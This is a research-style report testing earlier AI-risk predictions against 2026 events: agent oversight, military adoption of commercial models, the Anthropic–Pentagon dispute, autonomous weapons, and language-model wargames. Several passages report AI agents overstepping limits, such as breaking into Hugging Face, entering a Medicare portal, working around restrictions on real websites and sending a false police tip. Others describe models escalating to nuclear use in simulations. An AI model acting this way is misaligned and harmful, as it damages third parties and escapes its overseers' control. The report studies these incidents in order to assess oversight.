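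A translated program is unusually easy to check, because it should do what the old program did. A company that asks an agent for a marketing campaign has no such test. People can therefore read less of an agent's work without necessarily losing control when a computer can check the result, but someone still has to judge the work when it can't.

### How long it took to notice

Testing finished code doesn't protect against what an agent does while it is working. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI knowing at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

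CTech reports that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents gained administrator control of several of Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company that day, still unaware that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI realized this on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that the company had already done so.

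The other case took far longer to discover. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack, and emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, on 10 September.

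Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI to*). OpenAI took about two of the nearly three months to notice, and the rest to tell anyone. Officials were also slow. The agency read the email on 11 September, alerted Australia's cyber security service four days later and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

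Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this unacceptable. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

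| Incident | When it happened | When the developer realised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude breaks into a real system during a test | January 2026 | August |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July |

OpenAI and Anthropic know more about agents than almost any of their customers, but neither stopped these incidents as they happened. They used the records they had kept to work out afterwards what their agents had done. Reviewing records afterwards is enough when the damage is minor or reversible, but an agent that can take over a system in 13 hours can do a lot of harm before a weekly or even daily review.

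The table includes only incidents that somebody found, and companies rarely publicise the ones they stop. Anthropic describes a few, including one in which auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down training jobs on hundreds of the company's chips. Nobody knows how the number of incidents stopped compares with the number that weren't.

The delays are also evidence that oversight was poor, not that it was shrinking. There is no sign that OpenAI had once watched such tests closely and then stopped doing so to save money, and it added more monitoring after the Hugging Face attack.

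The claim that people would reduce oversight for efficiency has **partly held**. In software, people now check a smaller share of what agents do and cite speed as one reason. But AI reviewers have taken over much of the checking, sometimes with better results, and there is far less evidence about other industries. The role of competition is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer automatic approval, and Anthropic advertises that its version resists attacks better than OpenAI's. But their customers would want to produce more code even if they had no rivals.

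### Tasks and strategy

Hendrycks also predicted that AI would eventually take over the strategic decisions "now reserved for CEOs or politicians". That would transfer much more power to AI than letting an agent choose which file to edit.

In Claude Code, people make most of the larger decisions. Anthropic reports that they make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. Similarly, in the Bun project, Sumner decided to translate the whole program at once and keep its structure, and he called everything else "tactics". At OpenAI, too, people still set the research priorities.

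Some users delegate most of the planning to Claude. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions in a session, it took about 16 actions per turn, twice as many as when the user controlled the details. Anthropic's customers have also built agents that trade cryptocurrency with little supervision, although Anthropic can't tell whether the trades are real.

The prediction about strategic decisions is **untested**. Data from a coding tool can't test it, because even the planning decisions in that data are small compared with closing a factory or buying a competitor. Formal authority would also be a poor measure, because a chief executive who signs every decision but always follows an AI's advice has handed over those decisions in practice, much like the testers who approved dangerous commands.

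### Skills and dependence

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that if AI did nearly all intellectual work, people would have little reason to learn. So far, people still have a good reason to learn. Anthropic found clear evidence of success in 15% of sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28–33% where the user seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge.

Most of that benefit comes from reaching an intermediate level, so becoming an expert adds less. Knowing how to program also matters less than it did. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs clearly succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. This offers some support for the Overview, because an accountant who can get a working program from an agent has less reason to learn programming, though just as much reason to understand accounting.

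Weaker incentives don't show that people have lost skills. To show that, researchers would need to test how well people work without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with people who hadn't used it. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands didn't measure skill loss. A tester who stops paying attention after 50 requests may do better after a break, whereas a forgotten skill takes longer to recover.

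Supervising AI agents takes skills that people may stop practising. He and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that long reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate and correct its work, an ability concentrated among experienced developers. Those developers learned partly by writing code and having colleagues criticise it. Young programmers get less of that practice if agents write the code and other agents review it. Employers have also been hiring fewer young programmers. Any resulting shortage of capable supervisors might take years to appear.

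A company can also use a tool constantly and still be able to work without it. The company that He and colleagues studied could probably return to writing code by hand, though much more slowly. Sumner says his team finds Bun's new code very similar to the old, so they can still maintain it. Going back would be harder for a company with years of code that none of its employees had read.

The claim that people will become dependent on AI and lose their skills is **untested**, because the Overview describes a later stage, when AI does nearly everything and people can no longer take the work back. People rely on agents more than they did in 2023, but they still choose most of the goals, and their knowledge still improves the results.

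## How far have armed forces adopted commercial AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivalry forces states to develop and adopt AI quickly. In their fictional story of automated warfare, officers first give AI systems intelligence about an opponent and ask for a plan. They let the systems retaliate without human approval only after the advice has proved good. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude suit the earlier planning role because they can read reports and draft plans.

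The Overview implies, without stating it, that AI companies would end up supplying armed forces, since a company that refused the work would leave it to a rival. The evidence here comes mainly from the United States. The Overview's examples from other countries, a drone in Libya and an Israeli drone swarm, were weapons, not general-purpose models.

### From a protest letter to classified networks

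Google's position has changed the most visibly. Under Project Maven, the Pentagon hired the company to write software that labelled objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). By 2026, Google's Gemini had become the first model on the Pentagon's own AI platform, and the company had agreed to put its AI on classified networks.

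OpenAI has given up some control over how the military uses its models. When it won its first Pentagon contract in June 2025, OpenAI said the Pentagon would have to follow its usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. Within a year, OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard of "lawful operational use", though it said it had kept some limits.

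The main agreements are listed below.

| Date | Companies | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, up to $200 million each | Prototypes for combat, intelligence and office work |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, $3.5 million | "AI platform training" for US Cyber Command |
| December 2025 | Google | Gemini on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work |
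| February 2026 | xAI, then OpenAI | Use on classified systems |
| May 2026 | SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle | Use on classified networks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and xAI | ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil |

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), said the four 2025 awards would help it develop AI agents for various missions. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published by the War Department (as the Department of Defense now calls itself), gives no prices for the May 2026 deals. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the deals' terms. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

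### Two hundred million dollars, or two million

The four awards of 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, but the Pentagon seems to have spent far less so far. According to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, the Pentagon had committed $2.0 million to OpenAI's award by the end of March 2026, or 1% of that award's ceiling. An amendment extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its value by one dollar. Anthropic's award also began with just under $2 million, according to HigherGov.

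This is well short of the original plan. Many big Pentagon technology contracts spread their announced value over several years, sometimes a decade, but OpenAI's was due to finish in about one (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon has committed more money to OpenAI through the small Cyber Command deal, which HigherGov lists as fully funded, than through that better-known contract.

The Pentagon's total spending on these models is probably higher, because it also gets them through other contractors. For example, it got Claude for classified work through the data company Palantir. But the 2025 awards are poor evidence of a military spending rush.

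### Two million users

GenAI.mil has grown much faster. It had 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. By early July it had almost 1.7 million, Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. By September, more than two million people had used it in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Three million military and civilian staff have access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, so about two thirds of them used it that week.

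Fewer people rely on GenAI.mil heavily. Harper (2026) reported about half a million "power users" for the same month. Warren objected that the Pentagon was citing the amount of use as proof of success. A clerk who asks one question a week counts as a user, and the total doesn't measure whether the answers were any good.

Much of the use is for ordinary office work. Officials have boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the department the world's largest bureaucracy. She told DefenseScoop that AI could dramatically ease its paperwork, such as filling in rigid forms and formatting talking points (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). The Pentagon says the platform has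 cut many tasks from months to days, but it has not published measurements.

Adoption has also been slower than the number of users suggests. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's platform on 31 August 2026, almost nine months after it opened. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the addition as long-anticipated. The Pentagon had spent months testing ChatGPT's security (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The classified agreements may have been slow to take effect too. When the Pentagon announced them in May, it was unclear which of the eight companies already had permission to run their models on its classified networks.

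These delays are evidence against the idea that rivalry makes armed forces abandon caution, because a military in a desperate hurry would have skipped the security tests, at least for unclassified work.

### From offices to operations

The Pentagon began using Claude, a commercial AI model, in connection with various military operations in 2024, according to a federal appeals court order (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that the Pentagon and other security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026.

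The US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in its 2026 conflict with Iran and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This resembles the first stage of the Overview's story, in which AI advises and people decide. The protection gained from having people decide depends on how carefully they check the advice, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. Kahn thinks the Pentagon must next train its staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much.

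### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was the first leading developer to get its models into the Pentagon's classified work. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed.

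In autumn 2025, during discussions about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. Anthropic also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen.

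In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree and threatened to label it a supply-chain risk if it refused, which would keep it out of military work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were contradictory, because he would be labelling Claude a danger to national security while treating it as essential.

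Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said the two sides were "very close".

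### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Lin of the federal court in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. She also found that the designation did not fit one of the laws, which covers sabotage by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

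The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, passed in 2018. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains.

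On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

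The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations, as Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute says (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. A commander planning an operation could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call.

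But this is a stronger reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, than to forbid contractors from using Claude in non-military work. Two of the appeals judges stressed at the May hearing that AI models are unpredictable "black boxes", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is equally true of the models that replaced Claude.

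### Did the less restrictive supplier win?

Anthropic's rivals quickly took up the work. xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems by 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei. OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The eight agreements followed in May.

OpenAI presented its Pentagon deal as having stronger safeguards than Anthropic's. Altman said the deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". On 2 March, Altman said OpenAI had rushed the agreement, and OpenAI and the Pentagon amended it.

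The amended contract bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons on their own where the law or official rules require human control. Warren points out that no American law bans such weapons. If the Pentagon loosened its own rules, OpenAI's limit would loosen too, whereas the limit set by Anthropic, the supplier OpenAI replaced, would have stayed in place.

Other facts fit the prediction less well. Anthropic had won the classified work first, with its restrictions, and government customers had praised Claude. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for publicizing the dispute and would plausibly have made a quiet deal with it afterwards. If she is right, a company with the same restrictions and less publicity might have kept the contract. The government also remained interested in Anthropic's best technology. In April, while the designation was in force, the National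 Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Its two-year award was worth at most $200 million, about two and a half days of revenue at the company's spring 2026 rate. But Anthropic feared that the wider ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the ban, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

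The Overview describes a market in which customers move to faster or cheaper rivals. In this case a single powerful buyer, the Pentagon, used the existence of rivals to demand better terms, then tried to cut a supplier off from other customers. Warren cites a report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to give in. Competition made this pressure easier to apply, since a Pentagon with only one possible supplier would have had to bargain. Hegseth made the same point when he mentioned the other vendors.

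Some employees at those vendors disapproved, and a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. If their employers had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had a harder choice between accepting them and forcing a company to drop them.

The claim that the less restrictive supplier wins has **partly held**. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with companies that accepted broader terms, but this was a single dispute with an unusual customer. Anthropic kept both restrictions and by the spring was outselling OpenAI among organisations.

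### Rivalry or paperwork?

American officials often justify their AI programme by pointing to adversaries, as Hendrycks and colleagues expected. In 2025 the CDAO said AI would help the armed forces keep their "strategic advantage", and the War Department wants to build an "AI-first fighting force". When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI official answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reported.

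But such statements can also help win support for a budget, and neither of the Pentagon's two announcements of AI deals mentions China. The timing of the May agreements has a more ordinary explanation, which is that the Pentagon had fallen out with its only supplier. Michael said the Pentagon had realised it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that its one partner did not want to work on the Pentagon's terms. Any large organisation in that position would look for other suppliers, with or without a rival like China.

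The same is true of most of what GenAI.mil is known to do, since an army with no rivals would still have paperwork. Rivalry better explains the military's use of AI in intelligence and planning, where the aim is to be faster than the opponent, and its refusal to consider slowing down.

An arms race also needs a second side that reacts. Chinese researchers are following the American deals closely, and one institute analysed them in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Neither this interest nor the American contracts show that China's armed forces have sped up in response. They could be moving faster or more slowly than the Pentagon, or in a different direction.

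The claim that rivalry would push armed forces to adopt AI quickly has **partly held**, based on evidence from one country. The Pentagon gave most of its staff access to AI within nine months, and its officials cite adversaries as a reason to continue adopting it. But its known spending commitments are small, its security checks took months, and it had ordinary reasons unrelated to rivalry for many of its purchases.

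## Do machines now choose targets, and has automated conflict escalated by accident?

The US military says its AI tools give advice and people make the final decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues expected this arrangement to break down in stages. Weapons that pick their own targets would spread, combat would become too fast for people, and armed forces would let machines retaliate without approval. One faulty system could then start a flash war before anyone could step in.

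A flash war would need all of these steps, so evidence that the early ones have happened doesn't show that the last one has. The Overview also predicts that stealthy AI-driven cyberattacks could lead a country to retaliate against the wrong party, and that weapons sparing a country's own soldiers could make its leaders more willing to fight.

### The examples from 2023

Hendrycks and colleagues cited a 2020 series of virtual dogfights in which an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. These fights tested flying skill against a single known opponent. Choosing a target in a real war also requires telling an enemy from a civilian or an ally, which the simulation didn't test.

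They also wrote that fully autonomous drones were "likely" first used in battle in Libya in March 2020. They cited a United Nations panel of experts, which reported in 2021 that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. The panel described some of the weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. But the panel did not establish that any drone had picked out and killed a person in that mode, and "remotely engaged" could equally describe a drone with a pilot.

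The Center for AI Safety's example from Israel, an AI-guided drone swarm used in May 2021, also doesn't establish that a machine chose the targets. AI can steer a swarm and divide the work among the drones while a soldier approves each strike.

These cases are weak evidence for the claim, but they aren't evidence against it. Armies have reasons not to disclose that they let weapons choose their own targets, and a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person was controlling it.

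### Who approves the strike

Under American policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A system that recommends a target and waits for approval doesn't meet that definition, even if AI did all the analysis. Countries have not agreed on a definition in international talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

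The best evidence of how armies use these technologies comes from Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. A typical strike with one small drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

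AI does narrower jobs, such as helping drones recognise targets and navigate, and this is already routine in Ukraine. It is unclear how much further Russia has gone. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded full autonomy from start to finish and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but later in the same paper it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The stronger claim is part of an argument that the United States should move faster, so the more cautious one is probably safer to rely on.

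*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that activists who want to ban autonomous weapons say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases but are not in wide use. Their claim that use is limited is more credible because they have reason to describe the problem as widespread.

In Gaza, the main dispute is about software that proposes people as targets. In April 2024, the magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking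 intelligence. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system.

If their account is right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each strike. But at 20 seconds each, an officer could approve strikes on 180 people in an hour. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 18 of those people would be targeted by mistake, unless the check caught the errors. Human approval therefore matters less than whether the person has the time and information to refuse.

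Less is public about the American conflict with Iran in 2026. The military has said that people made the final decisions, but that does not show how long they took or how often they rejected the software's advice. Such software is becoming standard in American operations. In March 2026, the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which it uses for intelligence and targeting, a formal long-term programme.

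### What American rules allow

The main U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). This directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires evidence that a weapon works reliably under realistic conditions.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. It bans no type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out, and commanders can exercise their judgement before they launch one. For example, a commander who judged it appropriate might order drones to attack any tank they find in a certain valley over the next hour, without anyone approving the individual strikes.

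On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security argued for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. That definition would still exclude a system like Lavender as long as a person approved each strike.

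The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the requirement for "appropriate" human judgement law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the requirement on its own, but the word "appropriate" would remain as flexible as it is now.

The Pentagon is also preparing to use far more of these weapons. On 30 September, the defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth top-level command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops such systems, began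 in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. The request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much, though Congress does not have to grant it.

The claim that militaries are taking steps toward delegating life-or-death decisions to AI **held**, though it is modestly worded. Drones that recognise targets, Russia's V2U and the American plans all count as steps. Competition is clearly a cause in Ukraine, where each side jams the other's drones, making drones that can operate without a pilot more valuable. Much less evidence supports the stronger claim that machines routinely choose which people to kill.

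### Fourteen years of talks

Countries that fear one another's autonomous weapons could agree to limit them, the remedy Hendrycks and colleagues favoured. Diplomats have discussed this for about 14 years under a treaty on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. The UN Secretary-General wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them at a meeting in Geneva that November.

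The meeting ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Delegates agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Russia had blocked formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), and activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The treaty requires consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

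Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but most of them are not leading developers of these weapons, and the countries with the most to give up resisted. Their resistance fits the idea that rivals cannot trust one another to stop. A simpler explanation is that a country that expects to be good at autonomous warfare may not want limits even if its rivals would obey them.

Checking that countries obeyed would also be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could turn a drone that needs a pilot into one that doesn't.

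### Is combat too fast for people?

The war in Ukraine has given both sides reasons to automate that matter more than speed. When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, most drones crash or drift off course. Each strike also takes several trained people. A drone that could finish its mission alone would solve both problems.

Speed matters more in air defence. Since 1980 the US Navy has had a gun called Phalanx that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would have only seconds to react. Navies did not then automate their other decisions in the same way, so automating one task because of time pressure does not necessarily lead to automating the rest.

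It could still spread as armies use more drones. Ukraine has around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Its soldiers keep track of them with a system called Delta, which combines data from satellites, microphones, drones and civilians' reports. Russia's military theorists have called Delta an advantage for Ukraine, and Russia is hurrying to build its own version. Analysts at CSIS who want the United States to automate expect future wars to involve more data and faster decisions than human operators can handle. Their forecast closely resembles the prediction in the Overview.

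The claim that the pace of war would pressure militaries to hand over decisive control has **partly held**. Enemies do put armies under pressure to automate, but jamming and the need for operators explain more of that pressure than speed does. In Ukraine, a commander still typically decides whether to attack.

### Automatic retaliation

Shooting down a missile is different from firing back at whoever launched it. Hendrycks and colleagues cited MonsterMind, a National Security Agency system revealed by a leak in 2014, as evidence that governments were willing to automate retaliation. The agency was developing it to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, but striking back without human involvement was only a suggested future capability.

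The Center for AI Safety cites a false alarm from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. The incident shows why automatic retaliation would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that any country has adopted it. The claim that armed forces will let machines retaliate on their own is **untested**, since a government that had done this might well keep it secret.

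Suppose a machine launches a strike by mistake and a person has to approve each reply. If that person refuses half the time, the exchange reaches a fifth reply only about 3% of the time, whereas automatic replies would always get that far. The 50% figure is invented, and frightened people might refuse less often, but even an unreliable check makes a long chain of errors much less likely.

In the 2010 stock market crash, the model for a flash war, prices began to recover after a futures exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. The rival traders all used that exchange. Countries at war have no similar shared system, so they would have to agree in advance on a way to halt escalation, and a hotline would help only if people had time to answer it.

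No flash war has broken out between major powers, and one would be hard to miss. Smaller automated exchanges, such as one program responding to another's intrusion, could stay secret. The claim that AI-controlled weapons could lead to a flash war is **untested** because rival countries are not known to have automated their counter-attacks.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have looked for similar spirals in simulations, with language models playing the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they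 used nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a tenser game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

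At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack, or worse | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

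No model made a concession, even a symbolic one. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, including threats.

Payne's game is also relevant to flash wars because it included accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation had escalated its less extreme nuclear choice. Gemini chose all-out war once. But 86% of the games included an accident, so most accidents did not end in all-out war.

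GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. A military that tested such a model only without a time limit could therefore misjudge how it would behave in a crisis that lasted minutes.

The game probably encouraged escalation, since every match had a winner and a model had little reason to concede. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The results also varied with which models played. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the match lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon.

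Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found far less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises that could escalate, and varied the countries and wording to make 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times by picking from a fixed list of options, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

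The difference makes sense because these models each answered a single question, while those in Payne's games faced an opponent that kept responding. A small risk at each decision can also add up over a long crisis. If the chance of nuclear use were 1% at each decision and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one use in 40 decisions would be about 33%.

The answers were also inconsistent. The same model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked such a model the same question twice might get different recommendations.

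Neither experiment compared the models with people in the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether human leaders would have been more careful. A 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, provides some evidence that they would have been. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

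These studies give good reasons not to put today's language models in charge of a crisis. They are weaker evidence about what armed forces would do with the models' advice, because none of the simulations included a person who could reject it.

### Who controls nuclear launch

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

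So far, this is evidence against the idea that rivalry will push countries to automate nuclear launch. But the promises are easy to make and hard for anyone else to check. They also leave countries free to use AI to interpret warnings and draw up options, and a president with a few minutes to decide would depend heavily on both.

Petrov doubted his warning system partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, too few to make sense as an American first strike. An officer might find it harder to doubt an AI system that had been right for years and gave a plausible explanation for its warning. The country would still have kept its promise to leave the decision to a person.

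### More cyberattacks, and the wrong suspect

Cyberattacks by people using AI rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was at least seven times that of the spring, but it is unclear how many breaches involved AI. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

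The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted that AI could make cyberattacks more numerous and more destructive. This evidence supports the prediction about their number better than the one about their destructiveness.

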